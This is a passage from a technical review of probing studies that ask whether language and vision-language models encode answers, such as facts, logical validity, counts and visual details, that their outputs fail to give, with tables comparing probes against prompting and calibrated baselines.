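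A stricter test is whether a probe works as well on another model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a target model's correctness from its own representation of a question or from a different model's. It used three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a text-embedding model. On standard test sets, the target's own states gave little or no advantage over the best alternative. The difference in AUC ranged from −0.012 to 0.021 on three sets of factual questions, and was zero or negative on two sets of mathematics problems. Only Gemma's own states had a consistent advantage on the factual questions, and they were usually the best for predicting the other models' correctness too.

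One reason is that the models tend to get the same questions right. They agreed on about 80% of the factual questions, so anything that predicts one model's success tends to predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, the target's own states had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still had none in mathematics. This fits the idea that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself.

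The disagreement test somewhat favours the target's own states. If another model's states contain a sign of that model's success, a probe trained on them will have learned to use it, and on these questions the sign is always misleading. But that can happen only if hidden states carry information specific to their own model, so the result supports the main conclusion even if this bias contributes to it. The advantage is small, though, and most of what these probes detect is available from outside the model.

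The model's output is another source of cheap evidence. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built an error detector from the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe on the hidden states and measured

Δ = AUC(output and hidden states) − AUC(output only).

Two models were tested on two kinds of cybersecurity question. One kind asks for the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and the other is multiple choice.

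| Model and task | Hidden states only | Output only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe alone does best on identifiers, where it adds the least. For Qwen, the identifier's text alone gives an AUC of 0.983, which leaves little to gain. The gains are more alike when measured by 1 − AUC, the share of pairs ranked wrongly. Adding hidden states removes 14% to 24% of these errors.

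The gain also depends on how good the output-only detector is. Llama's multiple-choice answers usually included an explanation. When Li and colleagues gave the output-only detector the full explanation as well as the chosen option, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The combined detector's performance hardly changed, so part of the original gain came from information that was already in Llama's explanations.

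### Baselines for comparing a probe with a prompt

- Guessing, both at random and by always naming the most common class, scored with the same measure as the probe and the prompt.
- A well-tested prompt, with several wordings, solved examples and a corrected threshold. The probe should also be tested with few labels, and on more than one wording, since the direction it finds can depend on the prompt.
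- The same probe on the same network with random weights, repeated for several random networks and for each type of input.
- The same probe trained on random labels that preserve any cue it might exploit, such as word identity or position.
- A classifier that sees only the raw input or, when the probe judges an answer, the text of the question and answer.
- A probe on another model's hidden states, if the claim is that a model has special information about itself. The scores should include the questions on which the two models disagree.
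- The best available detector based on the model's output, with and without the hidden states, if the claim is that they add something.
- For a claim that the model uses the information, a test that removes it, compared with removing as many random directions.

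## Do language models encode answers that their outputs do not give?

Language models encode some answers that their outputs don't give. But in the most tightly controlled test so far, most of the missing information was in the model's answer probabilities, and correcting a single threshold recovered much of it. The best evidence for encoded answers missing even from these probabilities involves obscure facts.

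### Searching for truth without labels

A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may give answers that merely look right to them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems by reading answers from a model's hidden states. They used no labels because they wanted the method to work on questions people can't check.

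Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer. For "Are cats mammals?", the model processes the question once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe then turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that each version is true. Training minimises the average of

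L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions 50%. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 50% for both gives 0.25.

These are average accuracies for five models on ten datasets:

| Method | Uses labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | No | 62.8% |
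| Zero-shot prompting with a corrected threshold | No | 67.2% |
| CCS | No | 71.2% |
| Ordinary linear probe | Yes | 83.7% |

The corrected threshold makes the model give each answer half the time, which suits these datasets because their classes are balanced. This correction accounts for 4.4 of the 8.4 points by which CCS beats plain prompting, so about half of the apparent hidden knowledge in the first prominent result of this kind was a calibration error.

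Another test by Burns and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, even with the corrected threshold. The accuracy of CCS on the same model's hidden states went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from other yes-or-no properties. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has zero loss, because p⁺ and p⁻ add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0. The property CCS finds therefore depends on which is most prominent in the hidden states.

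They confirmed this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than guessing on whether a review was positive, and in many runs it learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion. The later studies in this section train their probes on labelled answers. The labels specify what the probe should detect, but they also provide information that the prompted model doesn't get.

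### The signal at the answer itself

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion weights answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they used. If the model writes a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, for example, the best place to probe is the word "Hartford" rather than the end of the sentence.

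The table gives AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to when gender stereotypes suggest the wrong person.

| Error detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
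| Probe on the last token of the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's lead varies between models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, it was only 0.83 to 0.79.

The signal also doesn't carry over well between different kinds of task. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most did better than guessing, but they rarely did better than token probabilities, which need no probe. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several separate signals of correctness instead of one general representation of truth.

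Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of TriviaQA questions. The gains were largest on questions where the model did not give the right answer more often than any other, such as those where it usually gave the same wrong one. Accuracy on those questions was low to begin with, so the gain over a whole dataset is much smaller.

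Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest that such a probe mainly detects whether the model is recalling something, which often but not always goes with being right. They separate two kinds of factual error. Some wrong answers have no basis in what the model learned, and these produce distinctive hidden states that are easy to detect. Others come from a strong but misleading association, and their hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that earlier results on true and false statements held only partly, and that probes had trouble with statements generated by the models themselves.

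### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 attempts

A probe that correctly rejects a wrong answer may only be detecting that the model is unsure, which doesn't mean the model encodes the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore measure knowledge by ranking. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer a′. If S is some way of scoring answers, the model's knowledge according to S is

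K(q) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs).

Knowledge is external if S uses only the model's token probabilities, and internal if S can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B were two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them put "BMW" first and ranked the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Scoring them by its probability of saying "True" when asked whether an answer is correct did so in 5 pairs, and a linear probe on its hidden states did so in all 8.

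Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. No person, company or other entity in the probe's training questions appeared in the test questions, so the probe couldn't learn the facts from its labels. The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50, with gaps of 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama.

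For more than half of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list by hand. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had not produced it in any of the samples.

Ordinary decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the hidden knowledge, by letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples, raised this to 23.7%, only 1.4 points more than choosing the answer with the highest probability. The probe reached 32.0% when the correct answer was always on the list, but adding that answer requires already knowing it.

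A misplaced threshold can't explain the 40% gap, because K compares answers to the same question, and a uniform bias towards "True" doesn't change their ranking. The comparison does favour the probe, which was trained on labelled answers, whereas the three external scores involved no fitting. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to combine the external scores. The gap also depends on how the evaluator asks the model. The "True" score was the best external one in every case, and for Llama it is the reason the gap is as small as 14%.

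### Parallel phrases in Augustine's sermons

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The researchers tested Llama 3 models on two kinds of analogy. In the rhetorical task, the model must find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that mirror a given phrase in structure. In the narrative task, it must find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if all the right candidates rank above all the wrong ones.

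| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B, probed | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 1B, prompted | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between phrases only | 0.98 | – |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the open models encode rhetorical structure but can't use it when prompted. The last row casts doubt on this, because a rule based only on the distance between phrases does better than any probe on the hidden states. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, and the hidden states came from whole sermons, so they could carry information about position. In the prompts, the candidates were in random order to remove such cues. Part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore reflect information that the prompted model never received. GPT-5.2 and Claude could do the task with the same kind of prompt,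 so it is possible without that information.

The tie on narratives is also weak evidence that prompting brings out everything a model encodes. When prompted, the Llama models ranked a right story above a wrong one between 45% and 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The probe had the same score as prompting, 0.35, so it probably found little.

### A model that always answers YES

None of these studies establishes where the information is lost between the hidden states and the answer, which is what Villuri and colleagues designed their logic problems to find out. Each problem gives premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model must answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. They made an invalid version of each of 600 valid conclusions by changing one detail, such as swapping two nouns. Since the answer is a single word, its wording can't reveal whether it is right.

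Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES to all 1,200 problems, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. But the model's logit margin, the difference between its scores for YES and NO, had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. Most of the information had therefore reached the model's output probabilities and was lost only when the model converted them to a one-word answer.

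Suppose, for example, that two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The valid conclusions rank above the invalid ones, but all four margins are positive, so the model outputs YES every time. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin makes every answer correct. Qwen3-0.6B's margins were on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold on 29 forms of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result, and requires no labels if half of the conclusions are known to be valid.

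The four solved examples that centred this model's margins on zero had much the same effect. They raised accuracy to 81.9%, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have mostly stopped the model from answering YES to everything, and to have done little to improve its logic.

The probe's score of 0.96 also overstates how much logic the hidden states contain. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.82, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sound odd on their own. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. In those cases, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

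### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than guessing, comparing the AUC of its margin with that of a probe can help to show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Access to the hidden states |
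| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | Neither of these |

The logic problems are mainly a case of miscalibration. For the other two cases, Villuri and colleagues used a task in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Every false position was the true end of another path, so the statement alone did not indicate whether it was true. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which they classify as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. Of all their results, this comes closest to concealment, because the margin is only slightly better than guessing while the probe's signal is moderate.

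Real results can fall between the cases, as these numbers do. Also, "absent" means only that a linear probe found little. The model could encode the answer in a form that such a probe can't use.

The probe's advantage on the logic problems shrank in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
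| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks in larger models for two reasons. First, the larger models' outputs make better use of the information in their hidden states. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions 75% as well as the probe's direction did, measured in standard deviations. In Qwen3-4B, the two did equally well. Second, there was less room for improvement. The probe removed about two-thirds of the margin's ranking errors for the smallest model, and about 40% of a much smaller number for the largest. An advantage of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero, but a probe still gave the right verdict on 63% of the problems that Qwen3-4B got wrong.

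The threshold error doesn't seem to come from training models to give answers that people like. Without that training, Qwen3-0.6B already had margins 2.6 standard deviations too high, while Qwen3-4B's were almost centred.

### When the answer's appearance gives it away

Orgad and colleagues let their models write freely, as users do. Villuri and colleagues also did this, asking models to write their own conclusions to the logic problems. Probes on the hidden states again seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. But a classifier given only ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, did as well or better.

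When correctness was judged by keyword matching, the text features had an AUC of 0.870 on new forms of argument, compared with 0.856 for the probe. When two large language models judged correctness more carefully, the text features reached 0.947 for Qwen3-4B and the probe reached 0.818. Combining the text features with the probe didn't help. This is because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are visible without looking inside the model.

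The keyword labels marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while the stricter judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels partly measure surface features of the text, so a probe can score well by detecting those features.

This doesn't refute Orgad and colleagues, whose factual answers were often just a name. "Hartford" is as complete an answer as "Boston", so the length of a name is probably a weaker sign of whether it is right. But *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 language models on four sets of factual questions, also found that part of the signal comes from the generated answer and doesn't depend on the question.

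### Exam questions and the choice of baseline

On multiple-choice questions, the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on how the evaluator prompts the model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, look for a single direction in hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. For each of fifty questions with known answers, they subtract the average hidden state after the wrong answers from the hidden state after the right one, then average the differences across questions. To answer a new question, they pick the option whose hidden state lies furthest along this average direction.

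Armstrong and colleagues compare this method with cloze scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 44.4% with cloze scoring and 66.5% with the direction. Across several models and subjects, the direction scored up to 32 points higher, a gap that looks like a large amount of hidden knowledge.

Cloze scoring is a weak baseline for testing whether a model encodes answers that its outputs do not give. It scores each option without showing the model the others, and other wordings of the right answer can lower the probability of the listed one. If a model fails under cloze scoring but picks the right option when the prompt lists them all, its outputs do give the answer.

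Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, use a stronger baseline, in which the model sees all the options before it chooses one. They train a probe on the hidden state just before that choice. The table shows the models' own accuracy and how many points the probe adds:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe adds | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe adds |
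|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | 0.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2% | 0.2 | 54.7% | 0.2 |
| BBH (algorithmic puzzles) | 51.0% | 4.4 | 45.1% | 5.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | 21.3 | 56.7% | 19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | 9.3 | 59.9% | 29.3 |

The probe adds almost nothing on the knowledge questions. The large gains that Armstrong and colleagues report on ARC-Challenge and MMLU may therefore come mainly from their weak baseline, although the two studies read the hidden states differently. On TruthfulQA, however, the probe adds about 20 points even though the model sees every option, and it also helps on BBQ.

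Park and colleagues suggest that on these two benchmarks, a preference for giving a definite answer overrides what the models encode. The BBQ results partly support this. On about half of BBQ's questions, the right answer is that there isn't enough information, but Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probe.

A less interesting explanation is that the probe's labels show how often "undetermined" is correct, while the prompted model isn't given this information. TruthfulQA has a similar problem because its questions invite a popular but false answer. A probe trained on them can learn that the cautious, literal answer is usually right. The model may distinguish the popular answer from the literal one but have no information about which the test counts as correct. Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction for TruthfulQA was nearly perpendicular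 to the one for science questions in two of the three models they compared, and that a direction learned on science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA. This is consistent with "correct" meaning something different on TruthfulQA. A good test would be to state in the prompt what kind of answer counts as correct, then measure how much of the 20-point gap remains.

### When asking works better than probing

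A model's own description of its behaviour can also be more accurate than a probe. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. Agarwal then tried to predict which of the five would be missing from the recipe for a new dish:

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each ingredient's usual rate, ignoring the dish | 77.4% |
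| Best of eight probes on the hidden states | 83.8% |
| The model's answer when asked what it would use | 87.8% |

The best probe seems to add almost 19 points over always guessing the most common outcome (65.0%), but it adds only 6.4 points over a baseline that uses each ingredient's usual rate. The model's answer adds 10.4 points over that second baseline.

The results again depended heavily on the wording of the question. When Agarwal asked the fine-tuned models to list ingredients they would avoid but a traditional chef would use, they named far fewer than one of the five on average. Someone who tried only that question might have concluded that the rule was hidden in the weights.

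It isn't clear how much the probe or the model's answer depended on the rule. As Agarwal points out, a Scandinavian salmon dish has no soy sauce even without a ban, so a predictor could do well by recognising the cuisine. The reported rates are also puzzling, because garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes used for the probes, even though the fine-tuned models wrote recipes free of all five ingredients more than 90% of the time. The ranking of the predictors may still hold, since all were scored on the same recipes, but it comes from a single model and 100 dishes.

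### What is left, and does it shrink with scale?

Gekhman and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain away because it doesn't depend on a threshold, the entities in the test were new to the probe, and some of the right answers never appeared in the samples. Villuri and colleagues' remaining gap is also real, but small in the larger models. The gaps on TruthfulQA and BBQ are large, but may exist because the models weren't told what counts as a good answer.

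It is uncertain whether the gap for facts shrinks as models get larger. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3-32B with 200 samples per question and found a relative gap of 12.5%. That is much smaller than the gaps for Gemma and Mistral but close to the 14% for Llama 3 8B, which is a quarter of the size. Model family seems to matter more than size in this range. Outside researchers can't probe the strongest commercial models.

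Researchers can test whether a model gives an answer in one context but not in another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can answer four separate questions about it, two of which ask about it in reverse. For example, a model might say correctly where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

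GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states.

Part of the reported gap between encoded and known facts comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds at all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of success at each, independently. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, even though the tasks and questions were equally difficult. Real successes are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller than that. The results on reverse questions don't have this problem. Models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer,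 but not when they could choose it from a list.

Written reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models encoded but couldn't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning also leads to correct answers that models can practically never reach without it, even over many attempts. It attributes this to the additional computation that extra tokens allow and to the recall of related facts, which makes the right one easier to reach. Recalling a false fact along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely.

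This suggests a way to test the most striking finding of Gekhman and colleagues. Their models gave short answers, so all 1,000 samples were attempts at much the same thing. If the same models produced the missing answers after a few sentences of reasoning, those answers would be hard to recall but still accessible. If the models still never produced those answers but a probe continued to rank them first, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

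## Do vision-language models see more than they report?

Open vision-language models often encode visual details that they fail to use in their answers. The evidence is good for recognising breeds and species and for matching shapes that have no name, but weaker for counting. Outside researchers can't run the same test on the strongest commercial models, so the cause of those models' errors is less certain.

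### Three parts to probe

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-style model, turns each patch of an image into a vector. A projection, usually a small layer, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors, followed by the question, and writes an answer.

This design lets an evaluator train the same kind of probe on the output of each part, prompt the whole model with the same images, and see where accuracy drops. Suppose probes separate house finches from purple finches with 95% accuracy on the encoder's output and 94% after the projection, but the model answers correctly only 60% of the time. Then the projection can't be the main problem. Either the information becomes unavailable inside the language model, or the model fails to turn it into the right words. A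 probe on the language model's output can help show which.

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out another advantage in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. The vectors at the image positions don't depend on the question at any layer of the language model, because the image normally comes before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones.

### Circles and crossing lines

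In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four commercial models seven simple tasks, such as counting overlapping circles or naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%.

They then probed two small open models, Phi-3.5 with 4.2 billion weights and LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5 billion. One task was to judge whether two circles overlap or touch, and the other was to count how often two lines cross (never, once or twice). The probes were logistic regression classifiers trained on the average of the patch vectors.

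| Model and task | Probe before projection | Probe after projection | Model's answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, lines | 99.5% | 99.6% | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| Phi-3.5, circles | 99.8% | 99.7% | 73.2% | 50% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, lines | 100% | 100% | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, circles | 100% | 100% | 83.6% | 50% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues conclude that the language models receive the information they need but fail to turn it into correct answers. Two results count against the simpler explanation that the models misunderstood the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the circles were far enough apart, and prompts with two solved examples or written reasoning didn't improve scores on the original images. But Claude is much stronger than the two models they probed, so it may have understood questions that those small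 models did not.

### Do the probes win because they have labels?

The probes in that study had a large advantage because they were trained on 8,880 labelled pictures of circles and 4,410 of lines, all drawn by the same program, while the models were given at most two solved examples. With that much training data, the probes might have done well even on features from an encoder with random weights.

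Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, reduce this problem by training a linear probe with the same labels at every stage, including the language model's output. They also train control probes on shuffled labels. These are their results for LLaVA-NeXT, a model whose language part has 7 billion weights:

| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe after projection | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
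|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.6% | 98.2% | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 90.2% | 86.1% | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| Counting up to four objects | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |

For breeds and species, most of the drop happens between the projection and the language model's output. The labels can't explain this drop, because the probes before and after it used the same labels. The written answers score only 5.5 points below the last probe, so poor wording, or a misplaced threshold as in the logic problems of Villuri and colleagues, accounts for little of the gap.

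The 30% may still be too low, because the probe averaged the language model's token vectors, which can dilute information that only a few tokens carry. The pattern reversed for spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, where the written answers were better than the probes on the encoder and projection. Averaging could also explain this, since an average over patches loses much of the information about where things are.

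Chandhok and colleagues blame the training that joins the image encoder to the language model. Only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concerned dog breeds, so the language model had little chance to learn which image vectors go with which breed names. Using a language model with 34 billion weights instead of 7 billion raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 91%.

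Using a readout that needs no training also removes the advantage of labels. *Hidden in plain sight* (Stephanie Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares standard visual readouts with prompted answers on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between photographs. For example, to match a point on one bicycle with the same point on another, an evaluator can pick the candidate whose vector is most similar. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal features had consistently done better than the models' answers on this kind of task.

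Liu and colleagues studied LLaVA-OneVision 7B's "value" vectors, which later positions can copy information from, using mostly training-free readouts. On matching points between photographs, the image vectors scored 36.9 when they entered the language model, and the best value vectors inside it scored 46.1. The second score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest among all layers and attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions. But the scores followed a clear pattern across the layers. For separating objects from their background, they rose over roughly the first half of the language model, peaked at layers 14 and 15, and then fell steeply. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers concentrate on producing text.

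### Things without names

Shahgir and colleagues propose that vision-language models compare things by naming them, and do badly when there is no name to use. They tested this with pairs of photographs of the same kind of object. A label marks a point in the first photograph, and the model must choose the matching point from four in the second. Some points have common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others don't, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. The test had over 11,000 questions for each kind of point.

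They made two further tests with the same format. One compares common shapes, such as stars and circles, with computer-generated squiggles. The other compares celebrities whom the model recognises with artificial faces. The readout again picks the option whose vectors are most similar to those of the marked item, without any training. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL 8B, where guessing would get 25%:

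| Items to match | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Similarity of features | Features minus best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named points | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% | 13.7 |
| Common shapes | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Squiggles | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% | 29.0 |
| Celebrities | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% | 8.4 |

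The gap is much larger for unnamed points and squiggles, but hardly differs between the two groups of faces. Written reasoning lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19 percentage points, and Shahgir and colleagues found that the models often made up their descriptions of them. The feature scores come from the best layer for each test. With so many questions about points, choosing the best of a few dozen layers can add only about one percentage point by chance, so that choice doesn't explain the gap of 13.7 percentage points.

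Named items also tend to be more familiar, though. A model has probably seen many more stars than squiggles, and the features also match unnamed items less well. Shahgir and colleagues therefore taught two models arbitrary names for the squiggles. Each training task used a single image with at most two shapes, so the models did not practice matching shapes between images.

| Names taught | Qwen3-VL 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
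|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of ordinary objects | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped, which is good evidence that names matter. But the models also saw many more squiggles during this training. A stronger control would train another copy of each model on the same pictures with a task that didn't involve names.

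However, models don't need names to compare shapes. When Shahgir and colleagues instead trained the models to match squiggles, using 1,000 pairs of images, Qwen3-VL 2B scored 98.7% on squiggles it hadn't seen. It also scored 99.4% on simple mazes, though it had trained only on squiggles. It couldn't have learned names for the new shapes, so it must have learned a more general way to compare them. The high score shows that the model's design doesn't prevent such comparisons, but not that the original model could make them, because the training gave it labelled examples of the task, as other studies give their probes.

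### Counting past the number words

Even when the right word exists, a model may not connect it with the image. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small vision-language model to count black stones on a Go board, with white stones as distractors. It learned to count characters in text up to 99 but saw boards with at most 49 black stones. They tested whether it would use the number words it had learned from text when a board had more than 49 black stones.

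The model counted perfectly up to 49 stones, but its accuracy was 0% from 50 onwards, although it still counted characters perfectly up to 99. Its wrong answers were often "49" or a small number such as 5 or 6.

The probe had no such difficulty. For each of the board's 361 points, it used the encoder's vector z_i to decide whether there was a black stone, with f(z_i) = 1 for yes and 0 for no. The count was then

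N = f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z₃₆₁).

Pang and colleagues trained this probe only on boards with up to 49 black stones, and it counted correctly up to 120. But the addition happens outside the model. Each stone was also the size of one patch, so the probe only had to recognise black patches, which it could probably do from raw pixels. The result shows that the encoder registers every stone, but not that the model represents the number 75.

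A comparison task gives better evidence that the model sees more than it reports. The model received a board and a list of characters and had to judge whether there were as many stones as characters. It had trained on this task with at most 49 stones, but was still right more than 70% of the time with 50 to 99 stones, where guessing would get 50%. It therefore encoded some information about quantities that it couldn't name. Above 99 stones, its accuracy fell to chance.

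Pang and colleagues conclude that the model learned separate representations of number for images and text. Consistent with this, in 74% of cases the attention heads it needed for counting stones had no overlap with those it needed for counting characters. A simpler explanation is that the model may have learned never to give a number above 49 for an image, because the right answer for every board it saw in training was between 0 and 49.

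That explanation is less likely to apply to Qwen3-VL 32B, whose training covered a vast range of images. Pang and colleagues tested it on smaller boards with up to 20 black stones. Its counting accuracy fell sharply above five stones and was close to zero by 15, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Probes could still detect the stones with over 99% accuracy through the first 40 layers of the language model, and slightly less accurately in the last 20 or so. This rules out a failure to detect the stones, but it doesn't show whether the model fails to add them up or fails to produce the word for the total.

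### When the expected answer wins

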